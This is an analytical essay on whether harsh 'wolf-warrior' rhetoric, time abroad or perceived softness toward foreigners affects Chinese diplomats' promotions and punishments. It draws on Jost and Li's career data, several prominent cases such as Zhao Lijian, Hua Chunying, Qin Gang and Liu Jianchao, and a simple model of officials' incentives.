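Tyler Jost and Yucong Li published that study, *The Politics of Promotion in China's Foreign Policy Bureaucracy*, in The China Quarterly in 2025. They traced the careers of 1,357 people who served as ambassador, assistant minister or higher between 1949 and 2023, and recorded 11,296 appointments. Their sources were the ministry's website, an official dictionary of Chinese diplomacy, published biographies of ambassadors, and memoirs.

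They then looked for what distinguished the roughly 180 who reached vice-minister rank. Each observation in their main analysis is one diplomat in one year, and the outcome is whether he was promoted to that rank that year. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds of promotion (the chance of being promoted divided by the chance of not being promoted). The model compares people at the same career stage and in the same period between party congresses, so it does not compare a new ambassador in 1985 with a veteran in 2010. The regressions end in 2014 because the data on international disputes end then. This left about 1,200 diplomats and 8,300 diplomat-years.

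The clearest result is that diplomats who spent more of their senior careers abroad were less likely to be promoted. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of time abroad, which the coefficients imply is about 30 percentage points, lowered the odds of reaching vice-minister rank by 48 per cent. A diplomat who had spent 90 per cent of his senior career abroad would therefore have about half the odds of an otherwise similar diplomat who had spent 60 per cent.

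This handicap grew even as the ministry became more professional and put more weight on expertise. The coefficient on time abroad was about −2.7 for 1982 to 2014, compared with −2.1 for the whole period. If careers varied as much in the later years as over the whole period, the cut in the odds would have been closer to 57 per cent.

Jost and Li think long service abroad probably hurts diplomats' chances of promotion mainly because it limits whom they get to know. They counted a tie between two diplomats if both had worked in the same embassy or headquarters department at the same time. The average diplomat in the data had ties to 19 other senior officials, but in 1993 Tang Jiaxuan, who later became foreign minister, had 45. Diplomats who spent more of their senior careers abroad had fewer ties. Another possible reason is that long service abroad makes the party doubt a diplomat's loyalty.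 If so, the handicap should have been larger during political upheavals such as the Cultural Revolution or the Tiananmen crackdown, when loyalty mattered most, but Jost and Li found no significant difference.

The researchers warn against reading their results as cause and effect. Perhaps the ministry keeps its most talented people in Beijing and would have promoted them anyway. As a partial check, they controlled for early talent, roughly measured by the number of junior posts a diplomat had held in priority countries such as the United States and Russia. Time abroad was still associated with worse promotion prospects.

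The table shows several of the appendix's coefficients as multipliers on the odds of reaching vice-minister rank. A multiplier of 1 means no difference, so a range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect. The estimates come from different versions of the model, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Characteristic | Multiplier on the odds | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Working in Beijing at the time, 1977–2014 | 4.2 | 1.9 to 9.1 |
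| One more junior post in a priority country, 1982–2014 | 1.16 | 1.08 to 1.25 |
| One more international dispute, 1982–2014 | 1.45 | 1.05 to 2.0 |
| One more dispute that ended in China's favour, 1982–2014 | 3.4 | 0.7 to 16 |
| One more treaty, 1982–2014 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.06 |
| Experience as a ministry spokesperson | 1.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 |

### Disputes and treaties

The finding that comes closest to supporting the promotion claim is that, after 1982, diplomats with more experience of international disputes were more likely to rise. Jost and Li used a standard dataset of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They counted a dispute toward a diplomat's experience if it occurred during an assignment in which he could have helped to manage it.

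The coefficient is about 0.37, which in a logistic regression means that one more dispute multiplies the odds of promotion by e to the power 0.37, or about 1.45. For a diplomat with a 2 per cent chance of promotion in a given year, the odds would rise from 0.0204 to 0.0296, which is a chance of about 2.9 per cent. Over a long senior career that would be a real advantage, but far smaller than the advantage of working in Beijing.

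A handful of careers could also have produced much of the result. The average number of disputes per diplomat-year was only 0.049, so at least 95 per cent of the observations involved someone with no dispute experience.

Experience of disputes does not show toughness either, because an ambassador who calmed a border clash counts the same as one who inflamed it. Yang Jiechi arguably both inflamed and calmed the quarrel over the 2001 aircraft collision. The University of Oxford, where Jost presented the research, summarised this finding as a possible benefit from "managing relations" during foreign conflicts, which sounds more like crisis management than confrontation.

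If the party promoted diplomats for winning, disputes that ended well for China should have helped their careers most. Jost and Li found little evidence that they did. The estimate is large but so uncertain that it could reflect chance, and they counted compromises as well as Chinese victories as favourable outcomes. None of the officials who later rose to minister rank had managed a dispute to a favourable end as a vice-minister.

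The treaty results bear more directly on whether cooperation hurts an official's career. Jost and Li matched diplomats to 7,066 treaties that China signed between 1949 and 2022 and counted those signed during each diplomat's earlier assignments. After 1982, one more treaty made almost no difference to a diplomat's odds of reaching vice-minister rank. For promotion from vice-minister to minister, treaty experience was associated with lower odds over the whole period since 1949, but the sample is small and the association is not significant after 1982.

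The foreign ministry does not seem to have rewarded diplomats for reaching agreements, but it did not clearly punish them either. Most treaties are not concessions. A cultural exchange agreement with a friendly government carries little political risk, yet Jost and Li counted it the same as a border settlement. They also looked separately at treaties with priority countries and found little evidence that these helped diplomats get promoted. Even so, the study cannot show what happened to negotiators who made concessions.

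### Whether the podium helps

If public toughness helps diplomats advance, ministry spokespersons should benefit most, since superiors and the public see them defend China almost every working day. In the raw data, former spokespersons did reach vice-minister rank more often than other senior diplomats. But the ministry may give the job to people who already have good prospects.

Jost and Li therefore compared former spokespersons with diplomats of similar background and experience. The coefficient for having been a spokesperson was 0.42, with a standard error of 0.556. That corresponds to odds of promotion about 1.5 times as high, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 4.5. Jost and Li conclude that the raw advantage probably comes from the kind of people who get the job. They may be right, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit from the job itself.

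Spokespersons work in Beijing, which complicates the comparison because working there is one of the best predictors of promotion. Jost and Li hold the share of senior time spent abroad constant, which removes some of any benefit spokespersons get from being close to their superiors. The remaining effect comes mainly from being seen and heard in public, which is what matters for the wolf-warrior argument.

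Jost and Li also tested whether spokespersons benefit from serving during a crisis. They counted all of China's disputes during each spokesperson's term but, for each ambassador, only disputes involving the country where he served. Ambassadors with more disputes had somewhat higher odds of promotion, though the evidence was weak. For spokespersons, the estimated benefit was close to zero. The ambassadors' advantage over spokespersons was larger, and statistically significant, for disputes that ended in China's favour. Any career reward for handling conflict seems to have gone to ambassadors, who dealt with the foreign government, rather than to spokespersons who denounced it publicly.

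Diplomats at the United Nations are also unusually visible, so Jost and Li separated UN postings from other postings abroad. They found no significant link between time at the UN and promotion, and concluded that UN posts bring no career advantage. But their model compares time at the UN with time in Beijing, so UN diplomats also seem to have avoided most of the handicap of other foreign postings, though the estimate is imprecise. This counts a little against the idea that contact with foreigners itself holds diplomats back.

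The data in all of these regressions end five years before diplomats became known as wolf warriors. The party wrote a demand for fighting spirit into its selection rules in 2019, and the leadership could have changed what it rewards since then. The study also covers only people who reached ambassador, assistant minister or higher. Zhao's famous promotion, from the embassy in Islamabad to deputy director-general, was below that level, so even an updated study would leave it out.

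### The study nobody has done

Lim and colleagues measured tone, and Jost and Li measured careers, but no published study in English appears to link what individual Chinese diplomats say in public to whether they are later promoted. Claims that harsh language helps or hurts a diplomat's career therefore rest on individual cases.

The study looks feasible. Sullivan and colleagues have already collected tweets from 187 official accounts, and Jost and Li have published their career data. A researcher could score each diplomat's language and see whether the harsher ones were promoted faster than milder colleagues of the same age, rank and type of posting.

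Getting a clear answer would be harder, because there are so few wolf warriors. Suppose the researcher identified 20 persistently harsh diplomats. About 13 per cent of the senior diplomats in Jost and Li's data reached vice-minister rank, so if harshness made no difference, about two or three of the 20 would too. If harshness doubled their chances, about five would. But even if it had no effect, five or more would reach that rank by luck about one time in nine, so even a doubling would be difficult to prove with a sample of that size.

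Postings would also distort the comparison. The ambassadors who used angry language most often were in places such as Venezuela and Iran, which do not normally receive ambassadors of vice-minister rank. They might rise more slowly because of where they served, which could be mistaken for an effect of their tweets. The bias would run the other way at headquarters, where spokespersons must use harsh language in their job and also benefit from being in Beijing. It would be better to include promotions at lower ranks too, since they are more common, but the ministry publishes much less about junior diplomats.

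### Zhao Lijian and the other spokespersons

Zhao is still the usual example of a diplomat who got ahead by being rude. His 2019 promotion made him a deputy head of department, and when he stopped being spokesperson in 2023 he became deputy director-general of the Department of Boundary and Ocean Affairs, according to Caixin's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian Transferred to Ocean Affairs Department* (2023). Although he gained an enormous audience in between, the two jobs have the same rank.

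The Japan Times (2023) reported that he had almost 8 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, by the time he stopped being a spokesman. China Media Project noted that Chinese internet users called him the "Voice of the Ministry of Magic", a pun on the ministry's English acronym, which sounds like the Chinese word for magic. If public popularity could get a diplomat promoted, he should have been promoted.

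He was still in the same job more than three years later. A web page of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs with entries up to late August 2026 lists him as one of four deputy directors-general in the department, under Director-General Hou Yanqi. By then he had spent seven years at the same rank. The work is less obscure than it sounds, because the department handles the South China Sea, and its head lodged "stern protests" with the Philippines as recently as July 2026. Still, observers in 2019 had predicted a different career for him.

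Some of Zhao's fellow spokespersons did better. Geng Shuang became one of China's deputy permanent representatives at the United Nations in 2020. Wang Wenbin, who shared the briefings with Zhao for more than two years, became ambassador to Cambodia in 2024. Lim and colleagues found that the spokespersons differed only slightly in tone at press conferences, so Zhao's language there probably does not explain the difference in their careers. Zhao stood out for his personal Twitter account, where he had blamed the US Army for the virus and posted an image of an Australian soldier cutting an Afghan child's throat. One could reasonably suspect that this held him back, but the ministry has never said so.

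Hua Chunying, by contrast, was promoted repeatedly. The Diplomat's *China’s Wolf Warriors Aren’t the Majority of the Pack* (2022) names her and Zhao among the most prominent wolf warriors. In July 2019 she published an article on how China could make its voice heard abroad, and ten days later the ministry promoted her to head its information department, according to the South China Morning Post. She became Zhao's superior when he arrived the following month. She was made an assistant minister in 2021 and, in May 2024, a vice-minister, the rank that Jost and Li use as their test.

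Her case is the strongest individual example for the promotion claim, but other explanations fit it equally well. She had been a spokesperson since 2012 and was already a deputy head of the department, so she was a natural candidate to run it. She had also worked at headquarters for years without a break, which Jost and Li's results suggest is a great advantage. And she was promoted before she gained most of her fame. The Diplomat reports that her Twitter following more than doubled between March and October 2020, when she had already been running the department for months.

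### Qin Gang and Lu Shaye

The ministry sidelined Zhao less than two weeks after another former spokesman, Qin Gang, became foreign minister. Qin had been known for sharp answers long before anyone spoke of wolf warriors, and in early 2023 he seemed to prove that a tough spokesman could reach the top. But after his years as a spokesman he had also run the ministry's protocol department, which organises the leaders' dealings with foreign guests and their trips abroad, and this gave him regular contact with Xi. He was a vice-minister by 2018, the year before the ministry's tone changed, and then served as ambassador in Washington. His rise could be explained by his toughness or, as Jost and Li's work would suggest, by his connections. His dismissal after seven months as minister makes his career harder to use as evidence for either explanation.

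Lu Shaye was harsher than Qin, and as an ambassador he did not have a spokesperson's duty to answer hostile questions every day. In January 2019, as ambassador to Canada, he accused his hosts of "white supremacy" in a dispute over detained citizens. Later that year he moved to Paris, one of the few embassies that have historically carried vice-minister rank, so the move would probably count as a promotion under Jost and Li's coding rules. This is one of the few cases where a clear step up came soon after a well-known insult. But ministries plan ambassadors' moves well ahead, and Lu was an obvious choice anyway because he speaks French and had served in French-speaking countries.

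In Paris, Lu insulted French lawmakers, scholars and journalists. In an interview in April 2023, he questioned the sovereign status of the former Soviet republics, including Ukraine, which angered much of Europe, and the foreign ministry in Beijing publicly contradicted him. Duan expected him to retire soon, but he stayed in Paris for more than another year. In early 2025, after he had turned 60, he became the Chinese government's special representative for European affairs. His outbursts did not end his career, but the appointment does not prove that they helped him. The new post carries prestige but little authority, and such jobs often go to senior diplomats near the end of their careers.

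### Moderates and negotiators

The short cut matters less if mild diplomats can reach the same posts by the ordinary route, and some clearly have. Cui Tiankai was ambassador in Washington from 2013 to 2021, longer than anyone before him. When an interviewer asked him about Zhao's US Army theory, he refused to interpret the tweets and treated them as the opinions of a "particular individual", Duan wrote. Cui stayed in the post for another year and retired at 68. But he already held vice-minister rank and was past the age at which most officials retire, so moderation was less risky for him than for a 45-year-old counsellor hoping to become an ambassador.

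Xie Feng, who became ambassador in Washington in May 2023, has used both harsh and mild language. As the foreign ministry's commissioner in Hong Kong during the protests of 2019, he repeatedly denounced foreign interference. In July 2021, as a vice-minister, he told the American deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, that some Americans were treating China as an imagined enemy. As ambassador he has mostly spoken about stabilising relations and increasing exchanges. He seems to have adapted his language to each job, and he kept being promoted, so it would be misleading to code him as either a wolf warrior or a dove.

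Trade officials are a useful comparison because their careers depend on the commerce ministry. Li Chenggang, a former trade lawyer, had run that ministry's treaty and law department and then represented China at the World Trade Organization. In April 2025, during the tariff confrontation with Washington, he became China's chief international trade negotiator. Six months later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly called him "unhinged". Bessent said Li had come to Washington uninvited in August and threatened chaos if the United States went ahead with port fees on Chinese ships.

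Within days Beijing named a new ambassador to the World Trade Organization in Li's place, but later that month he was in Kuala Lumpur for the talks with Bessent that led to a trade truce. The replacement was probably a formality, because he had already moved to the negotiating job in April, though some commentators took it for a demotion. The Americans' complaint evidently did not lead Beijing to remove him from that job, which might have looked like a concession. But he had won his promotion before the quarrel, after two decades of work on treaties and trade law. His case is better evidence that Beijing tolerates confrontation from a negotiator it trusts than that it selects negotiators for being confrontational.

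### Why the famous cases mislead

There are only a few of these careers, and each fits more than one explanation. A larger problem is that the diplomats everyone discusses are not a fair sample. Foreign journalists write about prominent diplomats, who are often prominent because they already have visible jobs. If many famous wolf warriors hold good posts, this may only show that people with good posts become famous. An angry second secretary whose superiors told him to stop tweeting, or passed him over for promotion, would probably never make the news.

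Milder diplomats who rise are also easy to miss. Most vice-ministers and ambassadors in important capitals are not known for any insult, and newspapers do not report their appointments as rewards for restraint. A proper test would compare harsh and mild diplomats, including those in each group who did not rise. Discussion of Zhao and Hua covers some of the harsh diplomats, both those who rose and those who did not, but almost none of the mild ones. Lim and colleagues similarly criticise earlier research for relying on episodes involving a few prominent diplomats.

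The careers of the two best-known wolf warriors, Hua and Zhao, do not show whether harshness helps a diplomat get promoted. Hua rose two grades after 2019, while Zhao did not rise again after his first promotion. The difference may be due to how far each strayed from the party line, to seniority, or to connections that outsiders know nothing about.

### A tactic or a type of person

In *Who Are China's Diplomats?*, a Georgetown University report from February 2026, Scobell, Li and McFarland conclude that "wolf warrior" is best understood as a tactic that the party has long used, not as a description of its diplomats or of a rising generation among them. This contradicts an assumption behind the search for a career reward, that wolf warriors are a distinct kind of diplomat whom the system can favour or hold back. Scobell, Li and McFarland compiled biographical data on 169 serving ambassadors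 and also examined the senior leaders who supervise China's diplomacy, whom they call "diplomats-in-chief".

Their main evidence is that the ambassadors have become steadily more professional, with each generation better educated and better at foreign languages than the last. Jost and Li found the same trend over a longer period. The share of senior diplomats with higher education rose from 42 per cent in 1982 to 96 per cent by 2003, and the share with a military background fell from 66 per cent in 1982 to 1 per cent by 1998. Harshness has increased even though China's diplomats are better trained than ever, so crudeness or inexperience probably does not explain it.

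This weakens Loh's suggestion that a generational shift helped cause the new tone, but does not refute it. Younger diplomats could be both better educated and more nationalistic, and biographies record degrees and postings but not convictions. For the same reason, the data on 169 ambassadors cannot by themselves show that harsh language is a tactic. That conclusion depends on the history of the party's diplomacy, in which the same diplomatic corps has been charming in some periods and abusive in others.

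Scobell and colleagues also describe a corps with military-style discipline and absolute loyalty to the party, and say that Xi and Wang Yi keep telling diplomats to struggle for China's interests. If they are right, the party looks for reliability, which would favour a diplomat as adaptable as Xie Feng. Zhao could be harsh, but the party may have doubted whether he would stop.

Ambitious diplomats, however, may have drawn their conclusions from the cases they could see rather than from statistical evidence. The young officials who gathered at Zhao's office in 2019 to cheer his return had good reason to think that his manner had helped him get promoted, whatever the real cause. That belief could have made others harsher for several years even if it was wrong. Anyone who joined the ministry later would have seen Zhao sent to the boundary department and Hua made a vice-minister, and would have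 found it much harder to tell whether harshness helped a diplomat's career.

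## What happens to officials who look weak or too close to foreigners

A diplomat who doubts that harsh language will get him promoted may still avoid looking soft if he could lose his job for it. Under Xi, the party has punished millions of people through discipline inspection, its internal investigation of officials for corruption, disloyalty or failure to follow its line. It is much harder to tell whether the party punishes anyone for being soft on foreigners, because it seldom explains its decisions in detail and usually announces corruption as the charge.

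### How often diplomats lose their posts

Jost and Li, who compiled the career data on 1,357 senior diplomats, also recorded which of them the party had removed from a post after an investigation for corruption, mishandling of state secrets or political errors. The appendix to *The Politics of Promotion in China's Foreign Policy Bureaucracy* gives a total of 118 since 1949, or about 9 per cent of the diplomats. Their chart shows the 94 removals with known dates, 85 of them between 1963 and 1976, a period that includes the Cultural Revolution. Outside those years they found only six cases in which an ambassador or someone more senior lost his post for disciplinary reasons.

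Under Mao and Deng Xiaoping, most removals were political, though not necessarily for softness abroad. Zhang Wentian, a vice-minister, and his wife Liu Ying lost their posts after he criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialisation drive, at a party conference in 1959. Since the reform era began, the usual stated reason has been corruption, as it was for Zhang Kunsheng, Li Bin and Shen Guofang. The stated reason may be incomplete. Li had been ambassador to South Korea, and newspapers reported at the time that investigators suspected him of leaking information about North Korea.

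The party might also remove people quietly, so Jost and Li looked for diplomats who had left a senior post within two years, rather than the typical three. They found 160, of whom nine had died in office, 19 had reached retirement age, and 132 had moved to jobs of comparable status. This makes a large number of hidden dismissals unlikely. But the check would miss a mild penalty, such as a sideways move to a dull department, because it looks the same as a routine rotation.

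The data also leave out the people with the most to fear, because everyone in the sample eventually became an ambassador or rose higher. A second secretary whose superiors ended his career over a friendship with an American would not appear. Jost and Li urge considerable caution about their figures for removals of junior diplomats. The safest conclusion is that ambassadors very rarely lose their posts for disciplinary reasons in normal times.

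### Qin Gang

The data end in 2023, the year the leadership removed Qin Gang after 207 days as foreign minister. According to USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, officials had attributed his absence to health problems and then erased references to him from government websites. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that he lost his place in China's cabinet in October 2023 and resigned from the national legislature the following February.

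In July 2024 the party's Central Committee also accepted Qin's resignation from the committee. At the same meeting it expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister accused of bribery. Letting Qin resign suggests that the party took a milder view of whatever he had done, though ThePrint's headline, *China's Communist Party expels former foreign, defence ministers from top-level executive body*, describes both men as expelled. Two former American officials later told The Washington Post that Qin had a low-level job, at least on paper, at a publishing house attached to the foreign ministry.

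The most specific explanation for Qin's removal is an extramarital affair, which an internal party investigation confirmed, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Magzter reprinted. The newspaper had reported in 2023 that the affair took place while he was ambassador in Washington, and that investigators were looking into whether it had compromised national security. If this is right, he may have been too close to foreigners in a way that raised security concerns, but his offence was not conceding too much to them. Qin was also unlikely to be punished for softness, since he had warned Washington of "conflict and confrontation" only four months before his removal.

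Qin's quick rise may have made him more vulnerable. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a party newspaper, argued in the Radio Free Asia article *China's foreign minister removed from power* that Xi had promoted Qin single-handedly, so any problem with Qin reflected badly on Xi. A diplomat promoted this way depends on Xi's confidence, however tough he is in public.

### Liu Jianchao

Liu Jianchao's case better fits the idea that officials are punished for looking soft. He joined the foreign ministry in 1986 and later ran the party's International Department, which manages relations with foreign political parties. Observers considered him well suited to easing tensions with the United States and its allies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Communist Party diplomat Liu Jianchao steps up role*. In January 2024 he said publicly that China benefited from the existing international order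 and did not seek to change it. He had studied at Oxford, and many expected him to become foreign minister.

In early August 2025 the authorities took the diplomat Liu Jianchao away for questioning and searched his house, according to Reuters' sources in Interaksyon's *Prominent Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao taken for questioning, sources say* (2025). His last reported engagement was in Algiers on 30 July. At the end of September the party gave his job to Liu Haixing. The Standard's *China replaces senior diplomat as questions persist on his whereabouts* reported that Liu Jianchao had still not reappeared.

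For more than a year, nobody outside the party could be sure that it had punished Liu. On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee approved the investigators' report on him and confirmed his expulsion from the party for "serious violations of discipline and law", according to Caixin's *62岁中联部原部长刘建超被开除党籍* (2026). The phrase is a standard formula that covers almost anything, so it doesn't show what the party found him guilty of.

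There are good reasons to doubt that Liu was replaced for being soft. The same article describes how he had earlier worked in the discipline inspection system, bringing back fugitives from abroad, so he was hardly a naive internationalist. His replacement, Liu Haixing, had spent much of his career at posts in Europe, including three years at the embassy in Paris, which makes him an odd choice if the party wanted to punish contact with Westerners.

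Liu may have been expelled for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, since the purge also reached generals and financial regulators. The Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people that day, 17 civilians and 16 military officers. Hu (2026), in *The Fifth Plenum*, lists among them a former party secretary of Xinjiang, a former securities regulator and Zhang Youxia, who had been China's most senior general. Hu writes for *Bitter Winter*, a magazine strongly critical of the party, but Kommersant's *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026) gives several of the same names, citing Reuters and NBC.

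Liu's foreign contacts may still have contributed. People close to China's foreign-policy establishment told The Wall Street Journal that Xi increasingly favours political loyalty in appointments, and an official with many foreign friends may find his loyalty harder to prove. But it would be wrong to count either Qin or Liu as someone the party punished for being soft on the United States.

### Officials who handle technology and security

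Officials outside the foreign ministry have at least as much reason to worry. The 33 expelled in October included Jin Zhuanglong, a former head of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees much of China's technology sector. Ma Xingrui, the former Xinjiang party secretary, had spent more than a decade in the state aerospace industry and had headed the agency that supervises defence production. Chronicle.lu, a Luxembourg news site, reported that in February 2026 prosecutors accused Zhang Jianhua, Ma's former deputy at the agency, of bribery and abuse of influence.

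Where the party has given its reasons, they concern money and factions. It expelled Zhang Youxia and another general, Liu Zhenli, for forming cliques, disloyalty and taking bribes for promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). Liang reported in the South China Morning Post that in 2022 the party also expelled Liu Yanping, a former anti-corruption chief at the Ministry of State Security, and alleged that he had colluded with a disgraced vice-minister of public security. The party does not accuse anyone of yielding to a foreign government in any of these accounts.

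The party also faulted Zhang and Liu Zhenli for failing in their duty to govern the party strictly. Chinese officials can get into trouble for failing to supervise others as well as for their own conduct. A department head who lets an engineer talk freely to Americans takes a risk himself, and he can avoid it most easily by forbidding the conversation.

The scale of the purge is unusual. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, or 279 of the 376 people chosen in 2022. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) reported that many of the absentees are probably under investigation. Joseph Torigian, a historian of Chinese elite politics, told NPR that Xi wanted everyone in agreement before the party congress in 2027. The next year is therefore a bad time for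 any official to attract attention, whether in technology, security or diplomacy.

Ordinary officials face a smaller but real risk. Discipline inspectors and their state counterparts have punished 7.9 million people since 2012, a senior inspector said in Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says 'eliminated dangers' after 33 expelled* (2026). That is about 560,000 a year, in a party of roughly 100 million members. If the risk were spread evenly, a member would have about a one in six chance of punishment over a 30-year career. This estimate is crude because some people are punished twice and some are not party members. Many of the penalties are only warnings, and officials probably face a higher risk than party members who are retired farmers. But a Chinese official almost certainly knows several people whom the inspectors have punished, though he may never have heard of anyone punished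 for making a concession.

### Everyday controls on foreign contact

Far more officials are subject to the rules on foreign contact than are ever investigated. Diplomats' habit of meeting foreigners in pairs dates from Zhou Enlai's time. It is a form of surveillance, but it also protects a diplomat, because his colleague can confirm that he said nothing improper. It still makes candour difficult, since a negotiator who wants to suggest a compromise informally has to do so in front of someone who may report him.

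The party also watches officials' families. China's 2009 law on diplomats stationed abroad bars anyone whose spouse holds foreign nationality or permanent residence abroad from these posts. Party rules from 2017 require leading officials to declare their private passports and trips, any marriage between their children and foreigners, and any emigration by their spouse or children. The 2019 selection rules that introduced fighting spirit also exclude most candidates whose spouses have emigrated. Much of this is meant to stop corrupt officials from moving their money and families abroad before they flee, but it also puts a child's marriage to an American in an official's personnel file.

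Two laws increase the legal risk of contact with foreigners. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents, data and other materials "related to national security and interests" as well as formal state secrets. The revised state-secrets law, in force since May 2024, adds a category of "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could harm an agency's work if they leaked. Officials with access to state secrets also need permission to leave the country, including for a period after they change jobs. These provisions probably restrict an engineer in a defence laboratory more than a spokesman, who mostly handles text meant for the public.

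The definitions are so broad that even an honest official has to guess, before handing a foreigner a technical paper, whether an investigator will later decide that it touched on national interests. The foreigner may also come under suspicion. In June 2026 the authorities in Kunming arrested Min Zin on suspicion of espionage. He is an American scholar of Myanmar who had accepted an invitation to an academic conference there. Joshua Kurlantzick of the Council on Foreign Relations (2026) thinks the charge is flimsy and that Min Zin's research was the real reason for the arrest. Whatever the reason, a Chinese institution that invites an American now has to consider that its guest may be arrested and that investigators may question the hosts.

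Foreign education arouses some of the same suspicion. In August 2023 the Ministry of State Security said the CIA had recruited two Chinese citizens while they were studying abroad. One was a ministry official who had studied in Japan, and the other worked for a defence company that had sent him to Italy. The ministry has an interest in alarming people, and outsiders cannot check its account. Some employers seem to have taken the warning seriously anyway. Guangdong province left foreign universities out of its 2025 scheme for recruiting promising graduates into government.

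Some officials who studied abroad have still reached the top. Yang Jiechi studied in Britain in the 1970s and reached the Politburo. Liu He, who has a Harvard degree, was a vice-premier when he led the trade negotiations with the first Trump administration. Both men built their careers before the current rules took effect, so a 30-year-old with the same education might do less well.

### Why a few punishments can be enough

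Chinese officials may have good reason to fear being soft even though few cases of punishment are known, because people who fear a punishment avoid the behaviour that would bring it on. Suppose that 100 officials would like to offer an unauthorised concession, and that the party would punish a quarter of those who did. If none of them were afraid, all 100 would offer one and the party would punish 25. If fear stopped 96 of them, the party would punish one of the remaining four.

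Secrecy strengthens the effect because officials who are not told why a colleague fell have to guess. If the party announces that it expelled someone for taking bribes, colleagues who do not take bribes can relax a little. A diplomat who hears of Liu Jianchao's fall may wonder whether the problem was money, an indiscreet remark or too many dinners with Americans, and the cautious response is to avoid all three. The party may not intend this. Even if it only wants to keep embarrassing details private, the over-compliance that Shirk describes would still follow.

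The worst outcome is also severe enough to matter despite being rare. Under a system called *liuzhi*, inspectors can hold suspects for months without a lawyer, outside the ordinary criminal process. According to Radio Free Asia, more than 57,000 people are believed to have disappeared into it since 2018, and there is usually no way back. Most penalties are far milder. An official whom colleagues consider soft may miss his next promotion or, as happened to some diplomats, receive abuse from nationalist citizens. Nobody has counted these smaller penalties, but they could easily matter more to a typical career than the severe ones.

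The argument that officials act out of fear of punishment can't be tested just by counting punishments, because it can explain many punishments as evidence that the threat is real and few or none as evidence that the threat works. To be useful, the argument has to predict something about how officials behave.

### A simple model of concessions

In a simple hypothetical model, an official is deciding whether to support a concession to a foreign government. If he supports it, he gains G if his superiors later judge it a success and loses L if they judge it a failure. If he opposes it, nothing happens to him. With a chance of success p, he supports the concession only if his expected gain, pG, is larger than his expected loss, (1 − p)L. This means that p must exceed L/(G + L).

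If a success would earn an official mild praise (G = 1) and a failure would do him nine times as much harm (L = 9), the chance of success must be above 90 per cent for backing a concession to benefit him on average. He would block a concession that had an 80 per cent chance of working out well for China, even if he privately thought it a good idea.

Now suppose that he has political cover, a superior's visible endorsement that protects him from blame. If this cuts L from 9 to 1, the threshold drops to 50 per cent and he supports the same concession, even though his opinion of it and its chance of success have not changed. This may partly explain why Liu Huaqiu, who had the leadership's authority, could act as a secret go-between with the White House after 1989.

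The model leaves out the danger of refusing. If the leadership badly wants an agreement, it may blame the official who let the talks collapse. If that penalty is R, he supports the concession when p exceeds (L − R)/(G + L). With L still at 9 and R at 4, the threshold is again 50 per cent, although he has no protection if the concession fails. So fear does not always make Chinese officials rigid. An official who is afraid of Xi will concede readily if he thinks Xi wants a deal and will be angry not to get one.

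The model also assumes that the official has a choice, and a negotiator reading out instructions has none. It therefore applies mainly to what officials recommend to their superiors before the instructions are written, and to how hard they look for compromises that nobody has asked for. If several ministries have to agree on those recommendations, the one with the most frightened officials sets the threshold for all of them, and it may well be a security agency that gains nothing from better relations with Washington.

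The model would be wrong if, for example, officials who backed agreements that later went badly had careers as good as those of similar colleagues, which would mean that L is small. Jost and Li's finding that signing treaties made almost no difference to promotion after 1982 is weak evidence of this. But the leadership had approved those treaties, so the officials who signed them had political cover.

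The model would also be wrong about political cover if the same officials offered no more in a negotiation after Xi had publicly backed it than before. Because a leader may endorse talks only once they are close to succeeding, this comparison would work best where something unrelated to the talks, such as a summit scheduled long in advance, prompted the endorsement.

Officials close to retirement should also be bolder, since they have less career left to lose. This test is weaker than it sounds because inspectors can still investigate retired officials, and the party expelled Liu Yanping when he was 67.

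The strongest evidence against the claim that career fears keep officials from proposing compromises would come from memoirs or archives. If they showed that officials without political cover had regularly recommended compromises and that the leadership had rejected those proposals, the obstacle would be what the leaders wanted, and easing officials' fears would change very little.

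## How nationalist opinion in China affects officials

Chinese citizens cannot vote an official out of office, so their anger can hurt his career only through people above him. Superiors may see a diplomat as an asset if he is popular and as an embarrassment if he is mocked. A rival may use a public outcry against him. The party's leaders justify one-party rule partly by claiming to have ended a century of foreign humiliation, so they may also fear looking weak and demand toughness from everyone below them.

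Few officials can become celebrities. *China's "Wolf Warrior Diplomacy"* (Sullivan and Wang, 2022) identifies Zhao Lijian as the only Chinese diplomat who then had a personal presence on Chinese social media. He had close to 2 million followers on Weibo, although he posted no views of his own there for the first seven months. Most of his colleagues have no fans, and his fame did not bring him another promotion.

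The foreign ministry more often faces ridicule. But accounts of people mailing it calcium pills usually omit the date and the number of parcels, so they are better evidence of the ministry's reputation for softness than of pressure on any particular diplomat.

### Diplomats and online nationalists

Sullivan and Wang argue that diplomats have incentives from the public as well as from their superiors. Online nationalists applaud diplomats and supply them with material. Diplomats give that material official standing, which encourages the nationalists to make more. Two of Sullivan and Wang's three cases illustrate this.

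The picture of an Australian soldier holding a knife to an Afghan child's throat came from Fu Yu, an illustrator in Harbin who calls himself a "wolf warrior artist". He posted it on Weibo on 23 November 2020, and Zhao tweeted it on 29 November. Fu reposted the tweet within an hour. After Australia's prime minister demanded an apology, Weibo users produced more pictures in the same style, and Zhao shared some of them. In April 2021 a blogger altered Hokusai's print of a great wave to attack Japan's plan to release water from the Fukushima nuclear plant into the sea. Zhao tweeted it six days later. Japan's foreign minister demanded that he delete it, but Zhao pinned it to the top of his account.

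In both cases, six days passed between the original post and Zhao's tweet. Sullivan and Wang speculate that he was asking his superiors for permission or feedback. He may instead have been slow to notice the pictures, but the third case suggests that he did not act alone.

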